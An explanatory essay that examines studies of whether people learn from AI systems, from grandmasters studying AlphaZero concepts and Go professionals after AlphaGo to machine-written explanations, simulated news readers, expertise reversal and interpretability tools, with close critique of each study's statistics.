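The four human observers were all in the top 0.004% of internationally ranked chess players. One was rated between 2600 and 2700, and the other three between 2700 and 2800. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, but the published scores are anonymous.

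Each grandmaster received three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase:

1. In the first phase they solved puzzles without help, which gave a baseline.
2. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's best continuations. Nobody explained the ideas in words or told them which puzzles belonged together.
3. Finally, they solved new puzzles drawn from the same concepts.

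Schut and colleagues gave the four players different concepts so that they could test as many as possible. They counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. According to the preprint, a player who found the right move for the wrong reason got no credit. This makes the score a better measure of understanding, but it also makes the score depend partly on the researchers' judgment.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Extra puzzles |
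|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 1 |

(For the fourth player the preprint gives 44% after training, which is seven of 16. The journal version has 15 puzzles in its table but still reports a gain of six percentage points, which fits 16.)

Every grandmaster improved, but together they solved only 11 more puzzles, and the fourth grandmaster solved just one more. Only the first grandmaster's gain would be surprising on its own. If that grandmaster's five correct answers had been distributed at random over the 24 puzzles, all five would have landed in the final phase about 2% of the time.

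Performance rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Each concept had only four puzzles before and four after, so luck affects these figures a lot. A player who learned nothing and had a constant 25% chance of solving each puzzle would still improve on a given concept 34% of the time, and get worse just as often. Across 13 concepts, chance alone would produce about four rises, four ties and four or five falls, so the actual result is better than chance would predict, but not overwhelmingly so.

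Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. That standard error looks too small. The gains must be whole numbers that add up to 11, with eight rises and two falls. The smallest standard error this allows is about 0.32 (from five rises of two, three rises of one and two falls of one), so the gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. This is still some evidence of learning, and Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

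### One concept that a grandmaster learned

In one puzzle for this concept, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square that brings the piece into play and helps control the centre. AlphaZero instead put the bishop on g5, provoking Black into pushing a pawn to h6, before retreating to e3. This takes an extra move, but the advanced pawn weakens Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which are worth much less on the usual count, and get the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

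Another puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. White makes a quiet queen move that prepares to sacrifice a pawn in front of its king, again for a long-term advantage. The grandmaster called the queen move useful and the pawn advance "not natural". This player solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before training and two of four new ones afterwards.

Even Schut and colleagues find it hard to say what the two puzzles have in common. They describe the concept as exploiting an opponent's weaknesses to improve the placement of one's own pieces, but warn that this description may be incomplete.

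The *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* post uses the bishop puzzle to question whether the grandmasters lacked a concept. Provoking a weakness is an old idea, and a strong player might well think of it but reject it after failing to see, several moves ahead, that the queen sacrifice works. In that case AlphaZero's advantage is in calculation, and the grandmaster needed to calculate better rather than learn a new idea. This is a good objection, but it doesn't easily explain the improvement on unseen puzzles, since looking at a few solutions would hardly make anyone calculate better.

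### Concepts they did not learn, and what the test could not separate

The grandmasters did not improve on five of the 13 concepts after training. Schut and colleagues suggest that some concepts may be harder to teach, that the later puzzles may have been harder, and that players may have overthought them. Overthinking is plausible after a session spent looking at strange moves, because a player who now expects an odd answer may reject a natural move that is correct.

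The same expectation could also have raised scores. Schut and colleagues accept that training may have primed the players to look for counterintuitive moves in general, rather than teaching them a particular concept. They think this is less likely for top players, who already search for non-obvious ideas. But no control group studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles, so the study can't separate priming from concept learning. The student network did have such a control, in which it trained on random positions, so in that respect its test was stricter than the grandmasters'. Including final puzzles from a concept each grandmaster had not studied would have been a simple substitute for a control group.

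Puzzles were randomly assigned to the first and last phases, which protects against a deliberate bias in difficulty. With 12 puzzles in each phase, however, random assignment doesn't guarantee equal difficulty for any one player.

Counting only AlphaZero's answer as correct suits a prediction-based definition of learnability like that of Hughes and colleagues, but a grandmaster could choose a different move that wins just as surely and get no credit. Nobody tested whether the grandmasters won more games afterwards.

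### Go professionals after AlphaGo

Professional Go provides evidence from actual play and from far more people. The program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and free programs stronger than any professional followed in 2017. Records of major games go back decades, and players may not use programs during a match, so every game since then tests how well players do without help.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analyzed more than 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021. They scored each move by how much it reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the best move of the superhuman Go program KataGo. Move quality barely changed for the first 66 years, then rose sharply.

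Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game, and their new moves got better. Before superhuman AI, a move not found in any earlier recorded game left the player with a chance of winning about 0.61 percentage points lower than other moves did, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. After superhuman AI arrived, the difference was about 0.09 points.

Professionals could have achieved some of this by memorizing the programs' moves. To test that explanation, Shin and colleagues removed every move that matched the AI's choice, about 40% of the total, and found that the remaining moves had still improved. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, and by that point 99% of games have reached a sequence never recorded before. Replies to opponents who had just departed from the AI's line had improved too. This is better evidence of understanding than the chess study could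 provide, although it is observational, not experimental.

Other things also changed after 2016, and almost every professional had access to the new programs, so a comparison group is hard to find. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of research on AI and elite players, describes a study of the nearest equivalent, Korean players who had no access to the programs while in the army. They did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

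### Which professionals gained most

In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) compared groups of professional Go players, using 749,190 moves by 1,241 players from 2015 to 2019. Before free AI programs came out, the average move lowered a player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with the AI's best move. Afterwards, that loss shrank by about 30%. Younger players improved more than older ones, mostly in the opening, and their share of wins against older players rose from 53.1% to 58.5%. Professional shogi (Japanese chess) shows a similar pattern. According to *AI, ageing and brain-work productivity*, younger players won more often and older ones less often as AI spread.

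Skill affected improvement less than age did. Move quality improved by up to 49.3% among the weakest fifth of professionals and by up to 44.8% among the top tenth. A scorer using either group as the reference observer would have reached the same verdict. Choosing older professionals would have made the new strategies look harder to learn, perhaps because older players used the programs less. Choi and colleagues had no data on how much each player practised with the programs, so they can't separate ability to learn from willingness to try.

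The teacher's strength also matters. Choi and colleagues found no improvement among professionals after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program much weaker than the best humans. They contrast their results with Gaessler and Piezunka's research on the chess computers of the 1970s to 1990s, which helped only players weaker than the machines. A beginner could have learned plenty from Crazy Stone, so its learnability depends on which observer is chosen.

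### Whether the ideas reach weaker players

If an idea passes a test on grandmasters, at least a few people can follow it. That may be enough for supervising a chess program, if those people are the ones doing the supervising. It is weak evidence about everyone else, partly because the grandmasters' skill made up for missing explanations. Schut and colleagues gave them examples without explanations because champions can work out a pattern from good moves alone. Most club players would need the concepts put into words. Hughes and colleagues expected average Go players to lose track of AlphaZero's strategies before experts do, but a brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that taught machine-found strategies to club players or beginners and then tested them.

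One argument for choosing an elite observer is that experts pass on what they learn. Chess and Go have coaches, books and commentary, so a few grandmasters who understand an idea could eventually spread it to millions. The Lichess post does this on a small scale by showing the bishop puzzle with the pawn advanced and with the pawn on its starting square, so an ordinary reader can see why the detour works. Without experts to explain it, it's hard to imagine many readers learning this from a list of weights.

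Experts can't easily teach others what they have learned from a machine if they can't explain it. Graham posted extracts from a 2026 MIT Technology Review article, *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think*, on a computer chess forum. In it, Nam Chi-hyung, who teaches Go at Myongji University, says that top players have not yet worked out the general principles behind the AI's moves. Another player describes learning from the programs as "developing a gut feeling", which can help win games but is hard for a coach to teach. Experts may also be explaining their ideas to each other less. Shin Jin-seo, ranked first in the world in 2020, told an interviewer quoted by Choi and colleagues that replaying a game together and arguing about the mistakes had become "almost meaningless" because the program gives the answer.

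Experts may also pass on a narrower range of ideas than they could have learned. Professional Go players now train daily with KataGo and copy its moves, according to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found that AI renewed the standard patterns of Go but reduced their diversity, especially among highly skilled players.

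Amateurs don't have to wait for experts, since they can use the same free programs. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* mentions that both amateurs and professionals have noticeably improved with AI tutors, but it doesn't analyze amateurs any further. They may be learning something different from the professionals. In the comments on Karlsson's essay about Go, one reader has the impression from online forums that players mainly use the software to find the moves where their chance of winning suddenly dropped, and pay little attention to its reasoning. Another replies that casual players' habits are a poor guide to what top players do. If the first reader is right, amateurs are improving by making fewer blunders, and AlphaZero's new ideas may have little to do with it.

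The passing-down argument would be fairly easy to test directly. One of the four grandmasters could teach the bishop manoeuvre to a group of club players, while a second group studied AlphaZero's solutions without a teacher and a third studied unrelated puzzles. If only the first group did better on new positions, a scorer could reasonably treat elite experts' success in learning an idea as evidence that other people could learn it too, at least where good teachers are available.

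## Average learners: machine-written explanations and science news

Testing four grandmasters can't show how much most people would learn from a machine. An alternative is to test a group of ordinary people and use their mean result as the score. Researchers have done this for explanations of what a machine has learned and for science news written by a language model. In both cases, the choice of group and the decision to average its results matter.

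### Michie's criterion and its measure

In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed three grades of machine learning. Weak machine learning requires a system to perform better as it gets more data. Strong machine learning also requires the system to express what it has learned in symbols that people can read. Ultra-strong machine learning requires the system to teach people, who must then do better than people who studied the data on their own.

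Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, measure this as a difference between two group means. In simplified notation:

$$\text{effect}(D,H,M)=\bar{s}_{\text{explained}}(H_2)-\bar{s}_{\text{alone}}(H_1).$$

Here $D$ is the task, $M$ is the machine, and $H$ is a human population from which the researchers draw two separate random groups. Group $H_1$ studies a set of examples, and group $H_2$ studies what the machine produced after learning from the same examples. Both groups then attempt new cases without looking back at what they studied. Each $\bar{s}$ is a group's mean score. If the difference is positive and too large to attribute to chance, the machine meets Michie's criterion for that task and population.

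The population is part of the formula, so the same explanation can have a positive effect on one group and a negative effect on another. An explanation gets credit only for what it adds to self-study, so one that teaches people a great deal still scores zero if they would have learned as much from the examples alone.

### Explanations that helped and explanations that hurt

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, found that machine-written explanations could help or harm learning. A program learned rules for winning at noughts and crosses, and the researchers turned those rules into text and pictures. Most people already know the game, so the researchers disguised it as the "Island Game", in which players claim territories and win by holding a whole island or three of the same resource.

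Before and after a training session, participants chose moves in positions they could win in one, two or three moves. Half saw explanations during training and half saw only the correct answers. The analysis covered 58 people recruited online.

For wins in two moves, the group with explanations did better afterwards (p = 0.028). The short rule for these positions is to make a move that gives you two open pairs and leaves your opponent with none. For wins in one move, the explanations made no difference, probably because finding the winning move is no harder than applying the rule. For wins in three moves, people did worse after reading the explanations (p = 0.005). In an average over all the positions, the benefit and the harm would have partly cancelled out.

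The three-move rule has seven clauses when written out in full. Ai and colleagues suggest that a rule becomes harmful when learners have too many possible rules to search through, and they propose a limit that depends on the population:

$$B = m^{n}\,p^{(1+j)n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of clauses that everyone in the population can understand, $m$ is the number of rule templates, $p$ is the number of basic concepts and $j$ is the maximum number of conditions in a clause. In this game $m=4$, $p=2$ and $j=2$. From participants' written descriptions of their strategies, the researchers estimated $n$ at two for the online group and four for a small group of students. The limit is therefore 1,024 possible rules for the online group and about a million for the students. Seven clauses correspond to about 34 billion.

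The limit depends on what everyone can understand, so the weakest learner sets it, whereas the effect is a mean. An explanation could therefore exceed the limit for some people and still have a positive effect overall. The evidence for the limit is also fairly thin, because the researchers estimated $n$ from the same experiment they used to test it.

Ai and colleagues started with 90 people and kept the 58 with middling scores before training, so the sample was not random either. This selection removed people who had little left to learn and people who may have struggled with the interface. It makes an effect easier to detect, but it also makes the middling player the reference observer. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses, on undergraduates, German middle-school pupils and online workers, found no consistent effect. The researchers suspect the adults knew the game too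 well and the pupils were overwhelmed.

### Explanations written by language models

In these experiments and a follow-up, *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), people had to adapt the explanations by hand, which takes expert work for every new subject. The follow-up varied whether participants learned to merge lists before or after learning to sort them. In the 2025 study, Ai and colleagues tested whether language models could write the explanations instead.

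The task was to find a fault in an electrical circuit. One gate is broken and a lightbulb is off, and the participant chooses where to connect an extra power source as a test. The best test splits the possible faults as evenly as it can. If the smaller of the two groups contains a share $p$ of the possibilities, the test is expected to yield

$$H_b(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. With eight suspect gates, a test that splits them four and four yields 1 bit, and one that splits them one and seven yields 0.54. The researchers scaled the scores so that the best available test always earned 1. They then checked whether the strategy carried over to finding a clog in water pipes and a number in an ordered list.

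A rule-learning program learned the strategy from example circuits. Two language models trained on code translated its rules into English, and another model combined their translations into an explanation. Experts checked the explanations that other language models had rated highest and picked one for each of three lessons.

The analysis covered 144 people recruited online. Forty studied on their own, 62 received the explanations written by language models, and 42 received short ones written by experts. In the planned comparison, the three groups did not differ significantly on circuits (p = 0.32), pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41). With groups of this size, the study was likely to detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, so a modest benefit is still possible.

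The overall result may also hide a difference between learners. Ai and colleagues split the participants by their score on the first test question. Among the 56 high scorers, those with expert-written explanations beat those who had studied alone by about one standard deviation on the circuit problems. Even the high scorers gained no advantage from explanations written by language models.

This is plausible, since a short rule leaves gaps that a capable learner can fill. But the researchers had not planned the comparison, and they sorted people by a single question. That question also seems to have come after the lessons, so the explanations could have influenced who counted as a high scorer.

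Length is the most likely reason the language models' explanations fell short. For the lesson on choosing a test, the expert explained in 38 words that learners should work out the two groups each test would create, then pick the test whose smaller group is largest. The language models took more than 300 words to give the same rule. To find it, learners had to work through four invented tools, including a "Circuit Divider" and a "Group Size Calculator", and five steps for using them.

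As proxy observers for human learners, the language models acting as judges would have approved the wrong material. They rated the longer, machine-written explanations above the hand-made templates that had helped people in earlier studies. One explanation of the circuit strategy was wrong because it assumed that gates always lie in a single line before or after the test point, yet the three judges gave it scores of 8, 6 and 9.

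### The simulated readers behind KnowledgeGain

*KNOWLEDGEGAIN* (Soós, Jiang and Wu, 2026) applies a similar idea to science news. Readers answer the same six questions before and after reading an article. Each reader's learning gain is the rise in their share of correct answers, and the article's score is the mean gain across readers. In a first study, 30 undergraduates in science and engineering gained about 59 percentage points from professional news articles, 54 from the abstracts of the original papers and 27 from social media posts.

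Two of the six questions are true or false, and the other four have four possible answers each. Every question also offers "I do not know", which counts as wrong. Someone who guesses every answer scores 33% on average, while someone who always chooses "I do not know" scores zero. A cautious reader who starts guessing after reading could gain 33 points without learning anything, so part of the measured gain may come from increased confidence.

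Testing people on thousands of articles would be too expensive, so Soós and colleagues built a simulated audience. They looked at how much each of the 30 undergraduates knew beforehand, how often they chose "I do not know" and how much they improved. From these patterns they defined five types of reader, assigned every student to one, and weighted each type by its share of the 30 students.

| Type of reader | Students | Weight | Instructed behaviour |
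|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy abstainer | 8 | 26.7% | Skims, and answers only if the answer is instantly obvious |
| Cautious gist reader | 8 | 26.7% | Remembers a vague takeaway and forgets names and numbers |
| Average gist reader | 7 | 23.3% | Often remembers one key detail wrongly |
| Confident guesser | 3 | 10.0% | Picks familiar, strongly worded answers |
| Overconfident misreader | 4 | 13.3% | Swaps a key detail and rarely admits doubt |

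The language model GPT-4o mini simulates all five types. When it answered directly, it was right 91.6% of the time, compared with 35.2% for the students, with answers from before and after reading pooled. Telling it to act as one of the five types lowered its accuracy only to 90.2%. Xu and colleagues found the same problem in simulated pupils, which showed knowledge they shouldn't have had.

Other measures worked better. The simulated reader has to write a short note of what it remembers and answer from the note, not the article. It can also choose "I do not know". It gives each answer a probability, and the program draws an answer at random according to those probabilities. With these measures, accuracy fell to 39.1%, close to the students' figure. Soós and colleagues added the components one at a time, so their results don't show how much the five types contribute once the other measures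 are in place.

### What training on the score changed

To train a news generator, the researchers had a teacher model write several articles about each of 2,747 scientific abstracts. They selected articles with a positive simulated gain and trained a small language model on them. On 300 new abstracts, simulated readers gained 16.8 points from its articles, compared with 14.9 when the researchers did not filter the training set by gain.

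The trained model's articles included more of the facts covered by the questions. For example, one abstract described how eruptions at Yellowstone during a certain period produced basalt and rhyolite but nothing in between. The comparison system's article described both rocks but didn't mention that there was nothing in between, while the trained model's article did. In another case, the trained model's article gave the full mechanism that raised the ancient cores of continents above the sea, while the comparison article gave only part of it.

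Soós and colleagues then tested the articles on people recruited online, using 20 topics and 640 readings. The comparison system used the same small language model but drafted and revised each article without the extra training.

| Articles from | Correct before | Correct after | Gain in points | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison system | 41.0% | 85.5% | 44.6 | 0.719 |
| Trained model | 42.4% | 88.1% | 45.7 | 0.777 |

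The evidence that people learned more from the trained model is weak. The difference in plain gain is about one point and could easily be chance (p = 0.695). Readers of its articles scored 2.6 points higher afterwards (p = 0.032), but they were already 1.4 points ahead before reading. Their normalized gain was also significantly higher (p = 0.048), but that measure favours people who already knew most of the answers. A reader who goes from five correct answers to six gets twice the score of one who goes from none to three.

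The human study also can't show that selecting articles by gain made the difference. The trained model had learned from a teacher's articles and the comparison system had not, and that alone could explain the advantage. Only the tests with simulated readers compared filtered with unfiltered training, and those readers' gains correlated only weakly with people's gains on the same topics. Readers preferred the trained model's articles in 87% of direct comparisons, mostly for their accuracy, which is good evidence that the articles were better but not that readers learned more from them.

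### What a positive mean can hide

The mean gain can be above zero even when many readers learn nothing and others come away misinformed. The table below gives invented gains, in percentage points, for two articles read by the 30 simulated students.

| Type of reader | Readers | Article A | Article B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy abstainer | 8 | 0 | +3 |
| Cautious gist reader | 8 | +15 | +3 |
| Average gist reader | 7 | +20 | +3 |
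| Confident guesser | 3 | −10 | +3 |
| Overconfident misreader | 4 | −30 | +3 |
| **Mean with the published weights** | | **+3.7** | **+3.0** |
| **Mean with equal weights** | | **−1.0** | **+3.0** |
| **Mean without heavy abstainers** | | **+5.0** | **+3.0** |

Article A has a higher mean than Article B under the published weights, even though half of A's readers learn nothing or end up worse off, while all of B's readers learn a little. A generator trained to maximize the mean would learn to write more articles like A.

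The other two means show how much A's score depends on the weight given to each type of reader, since the article and the readers stay the same. If each type counts equally, A's score is negative and A fails the filter that Soós and colleagues used. If the scorer leaves out heavy abstainers, perhaps because they seldom read science news, A's lead grows.

The published weights match the mix of readers in a real group of students, but that group had only 30 people. Four of them were overconfident misreaders, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 30% for the share of such readers among similar students. If the share were 23%, with the other types reduced in proportion, A's mean would fall to zero. The students all studied science or engineering, so a general audience might have quite different proportions. Soós and colleagues accept that they need to test a broader public.

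Small simulated panels add to the problem. In the test on 300 new abstracts, only five simulated readers read each article. If the program drew them at random in the published proportions, about half the articles had no overconfident misreader on the panel. An article that would mislead such readers could then score well because none of them had read it.

A large misled group is unlikely for the articles in the human study, because readers gained about 45 points on average. The risk of missing such a group is greatest when the mean gain is close to zero, which is where the training filter decides which articles to keep. Soós and colleagues don't break down the human results by type of reader. Doing so would at least show whether anyone's answers got worse, and a scorer could then decide whether to keep the mean or use a rule that protects the readers who do worst.

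### Strategies passed down through a population

A mean score taken just after study also can't show whether anyone will know the material later. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) tested this by passing a machine's strategy along a chain of ordinary people. They recruited 1,155 adults online and arranged them in 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half the populations, machines took three of the eight places in the first generation.

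Players made ten moves through a network, gaining or losing points each time. The best strategy was to accept three early losses of 50 points to reach links worth 400 each, for a maximum of 2,650 points. A player who avoided losses could earn at most 2,000. The machines found the better strategy in under five minutes of training, but only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered it.

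Each player after the first generation saw the average scores of five predecessors and chose one to learn from. The player watched and copied that person's or machine's moves on four networks, without any explanation in words, and also tried each network alone.

The strategy survived to the last generation in nine of the 15 populations that had started with machines, even though nobody in that generation had seen a machine play. Brinkmann and colleagues counted a strategy as surviving if the best player in the last generation averaged more than 2,000 points, so one successful learner out of eight was enough. Requiring most of the eight to succeed might have given a lower count.

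The mean would have been less informative. In the last generation, the populations that had started with machines averaged about 1,815 points, and the all-human ones about 1,586. A good player who never accepted a loss could also score 1,815, so the average alone doesn't show whether everyone had improved a little or some had learned the strategy. Players' written descriptions suggest that some had learned it, since about 40% of the descriptions from later generations mentioned accepting losses on purpose.

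The machines' influence also faded more slowly than the gap between the two kinds of population suggests, because any gain measured against a comparison group will shrink if that group learns too. The gap fell from 405 points in the second generation to 229 in the last, and more than half of that drop came from improvement in the all-human populations, one of which had found the strategy by itself.

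The researchers had adjusted the task over ten rounds of pilots until people could learn it. In the first round, participants who were shown the winning strategy couldn't repeat it, and in the last, nine of 20 copied it without error. As with the ARC-AGI-3 games, the people tested helped determine how hard the material was. The strategy that survived in nine of 15 cases had therefore been chosen to be teachable, and a typical machine discovery might survive much less often.

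A population can keep a strategy that most of its members never learn. Suppose only one player in a generation knows it. Each of the eight players in the next generation has a 62.5% chance of seeing that player's score, and in the experiment about 87% of people chose the highest scorer they saw. If 40% of those who copy the strategy learn it, and the players learn independently, the chance that nobody picks it up is

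$$(1-0.625\times0.87\times0.4)^8\approx 14\%.$$

If only 20% learn it, the chance of losing it in one generation rises to 40%.

A few good learners can spread what they learn only if other people can see who is doing well. In computer simulations by Brinkmann and colleagues, good strategies did not persist when learners couldn't reliably identify the most successful players. Readers of science news rarely know which other readers have understood an article, so a few good learners may not be enough to spread what it teaches.

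## Novices and experts given the same teaching material

An average combines people who know very different amounts about a subject. A scorer might avoid this by testing only novices, which would be the cautious choice if experts could learn at least as well from anything that teaches a novice.

This assumption clearly fails when an expert already knows the material. It can also fail when the expert still has something to learn, because material written for beginners can interfere with an expert's learning.

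### Why help for beginners can hold experts back

Sweller, Ayres and colleagues (2003), in *The expertise reversal effect*, reviewed research on teaching techniques that work very well with inexperienced learners but can stop working or even do harm with more experienced ones. They named this pattern the expertise reversal effect.

Their explanation relies on the limits of working memory, which holds whatever a person is thinking about at the moment:

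1. New information has to pass through working memory, which can handle only a few unfamiliar items at once.
2. A novice has no stored knowledge with which to organize these items. Guidance, such as a worked example, organizes them and leaves the novice more capacity for learning.
3. An expert already has that organization in long-term memory and can recall it as a single item.
4. If the guidance repeats what the expert knows, the expert still has to read it, compare it with that knowledge and decide whether it adds anything.
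5. This uses up capacity that the expert could have spent on the part that is new.

Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, an article for teachers, adds a second explanation based on motivation. Support makes novices feel more competent, but experts may feel that it takes away their freedom. Paying experts for correct answers could help separate the two explanations. Payment should shrink the effect if experts do badly because they are bored or irritated, but should help much less if redundant text is using up their working memory.

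Oksa, Kalyuga and Chandler (2010) gave readers an extract from Shakespeare, either alone or with explanatory notes in modern English. School students understood the extract better with the notes, while Shakespeare experts did better without them. The experts could presumably have ignored the notes, but the notes still seem to have hindered them.

Most "experts" in this research know far less than a professional scholar. Kalyuga explains in *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* that the term refers to narrow knowledge of the task at hand and doesn't require professional mastery. A student who has finished last week's lesson can count as an expert for this week's. A scorer should therefore identify novices by testing what people know about the specific material, rather than by relying on job titles.

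### What the 2025 meta-analysis found

Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier and colleagues (2025) combined the results of 60 studies, with 176 effect sizes and almost 6,000 participants. Learning & the Brain reports that, on average, learners with little prior knowledge learned more from teaching with a lot of support than from teaching with little (d = 0.505), and that the result was reversed for learners with high prior knowledge (d = −0.428).

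Here Cohen's $d$ compares teaching that gives a lot of support with teaching that gives little. If scores follow a bell curve, the average novice with a lot of support would do better than about 69% of novices with little. The average knowledgeable learner with little support would do better than about 67% of knowledgeable learners with a lot.

These are medium-sized effects, and they compare two ways of teaching the same kind of person. They don't show that knowledgeable learners got worse or learned nothing from the more supportive version, and both groups may have learned from both.

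The effect was strongest in higher education, and few studies covered primary schools. It was weaker in languages and the humanities, so the Shakespeare result may be a poor guide to the effect's usual size in literature lessons.

The averages also don't show how much someone must know before extra support becomes harmful. Prior knowledge and support both vary continuously, with no exact line between "low" and "high". Two scorers could both test people they call novices and get different results because one group knew slightly more.

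A broader meta-analysis gives another reason to doubt that experts learn at least as well as novices. *Domain-specific prior knowledge and learning*, by Simonsmeier, Flaig and colleagues, analyzed 8,776 effect sizes from research on knowledge before and after learning. Prior knowledge had a correlation of 0.534 with later scores but only −0.059 with learning gains. People who started ahead generally stayed ahead, but on average they gained no more than others. Results varied very widely, so in some settings prior knowledge helped a lot and in others it went with smaller gains.

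Most of the experts' advantage on a final test would have existed before they saw the artifact. A scorer who looked only at final test results would miss this and conclude that experts learn best from almost everything.

### Experts as judges of what novices find hard

Research on mathematics teachers suggests that experts do not reliably predict which artifacts novices could learn from, though a scorer might ask them because testing novices takes time.

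*Expert Blind Spot* (Nathan, Koedinger and Alibali, 2001) describes a study in which 105 teachers ranked algebra and arithmetic problems by how hard their students would find them. Some problems were equations and others were in words. For example, a student might have to solve $3x + 40 = 130$, or do the same calculation to find a plumber's hourly rate from a $130 bill for three hours' work and a $40 call-out fee.

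High school teachers expected the equations to be easier than the word problems, reasoning that a student has to translate a story into an equation before solving it. But ninth-grade students who had taken a year of algebra solved fewer than 30% of the equations and more than 50% of the word problems. Many students can solve the plumber problem without an equation, by subtracting the call-out fee and dividing the rest by three.

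Middle school teachers predicted the students' results much better than high school teachers did, though they had studied less mathematics at university. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.733 for the 30 middle school teachers and 0 for the 39 high school teachers. A $\tau$ of 0.733 means that 13 of the 15 possible pairs of the six problem types were in the right order. The high school teachers did worse even though the students were much like their own, since American ninth-graders are usually in high school.

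The two groups of teachers differed in more than their mathematical education, so this comparison can't show that knowledge caused the errors. Nathan and Petrosino (2003), in *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers*, studied 48 trainee secondary school teachers. Those with more advanced mathematics education were more likely to think that students must master equations before they can solve story problems, whichever programme they were on and whatever they planned to teach. Lo (2006), in *Exploring the relationship between mathematics content knowledge and pedagogical content knowledge*, found the same pattern among 40 trainee teachers.

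One likely reason is that experts no longer notice the steps they take. According to Nathan and colleagues, a novice works through a problem deliberately and can remember and describe each step, but with practice the steps become automatic and the expert loses access to them. An expert who tries to imagine being a novice may therefore leave out the steps that cause novices trouble.

Textbooks may also contribute to these errors. Nathan and Koedinger (2000), in *Teachers' and Researchers' Beliefs About the Development of Algebraic Reasoning*, found that education researchers made the same kind of error as teachers. Both groups' predictions closely matched the order implied by textbooks, so some of these experts may have been repeating what they had read rather than imagining a student.

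The blind spot is only a tendency. One of the trainees Lo interviewed knew a lot of algebra and still expected students to find word problems easier. Teacher training may also reduce the blind spot. Nathan and colleagues cite Grossman's case study of six English teachers, all with strong knowledge of literature. When asked to choose texts for a ninth-grade class, the three with formal teacher training chose 78% of theirs from literature for adolescents, while the three without it mostly chose classics. Six teachers are too few to establish whether training helps, and nobody tested which texts taught students more.

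Experienced teachers would probably be better judges than researchers who have never taught, but a scorer would still need to check their predictions against real novices. In the circuit experiment by Ai and colleagues, experts picked the best of the machine-written explanations, and people who read these did no better than people who studied alone.

### AI assistants that adapt to the user

An AI system could avoid choosing between novices and experts by giving each person a different version. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* with an assistant for a business software platform. The assistant gave novices detailed, step-by-step answers with little jargon, gave experts short, technical ones, and gave intermediate users something in between.

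Each participant answered two sets of eight certification questions, one with the adapted assistant and one with the standard assistant, and had ten minutes for each set. The analysis covered 13 people and excluded three experts who never used the assistant. The scores below count only questions on which participants consulted the assistant.

| Group | People | Standard assistant | Adapted assistant |
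|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 5 | 49.2% | 56.0% |
| Intermediates | 4 | 56.3% | 51.3% |
| Experts | 4 | 68.3% | 74.2% |

These differences of roughly three questions or fewer across a whole group are too small to support any conclusion. The test was also assisted, so the scores don't show what anyone had learned. The study couldn't detect an expertise reversal because neither novices nor experts received the other group's version.

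During the exam, non-experts did not always benefit from the longer answers. Afterwards, four of the novices compared pairs of answers without time pressure and found the adapted one easier to understand about 86% of the time. The fully explained version may therefore suit a novice who has an hour to read it but overwhelm the same novice when only ten minutes are available.

An assistant also needs information about the user's expertise. Li and colleagues gave their assistant this information in advance, based on each person's role and experience. If it had inferred expertise from the questions people typed, it could easily have misclassified novices as experts. Novices often copied the exam wording, so their questions were about twice as long as the experts' and contained more jargon.

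Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, found that a language model can't reliably guess a user's expertise from a question. They asked GPT-4o to judge the same question five times. On one set of exam questions, agreement among its answers was 41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, and 28% of its answers were "unknown". They propose having the assistant ask the user a question or two first. But they developed its questioning strategies on simulated users, and simulated novices tend to know too much.

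### PatchLens and the inner workings of language models

The people who most need to learn from an AI system may include those who want to understand how it works. The standard tools for studying a language model's internals assume a background in machine learning. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) adapted two of these tools for people without that background.

One of them, activation patching, copies part of the model's internal state from one prompt into another. A model that has read "The Colosseum is in the city of" normally continues with "Rome". If the user copies in the right piece of state from a similar sentence about the Eiffel Tower, the model continues with "Paris", which shows that this piece carried information about the location. In PatchLens, the user does this by dragging a cell from one grid to another.

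The researchers tested 61 people recruited online with no formal background in AI. Thirty-two used PatchLens and 29 used Transformer Explainer, a popular tool that teaches how language models are built. Afterward, PatchLens users answered an average of 7.44 of 13 questions correctly, compared with 8.66 for Transformer Explainer users. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers for PatchLens users to 0.34 more, so Transformer Explainer may have taught more, but the result is inconclusive. Nobody took the test beforehand, so the scores don't measure how much either group learned.

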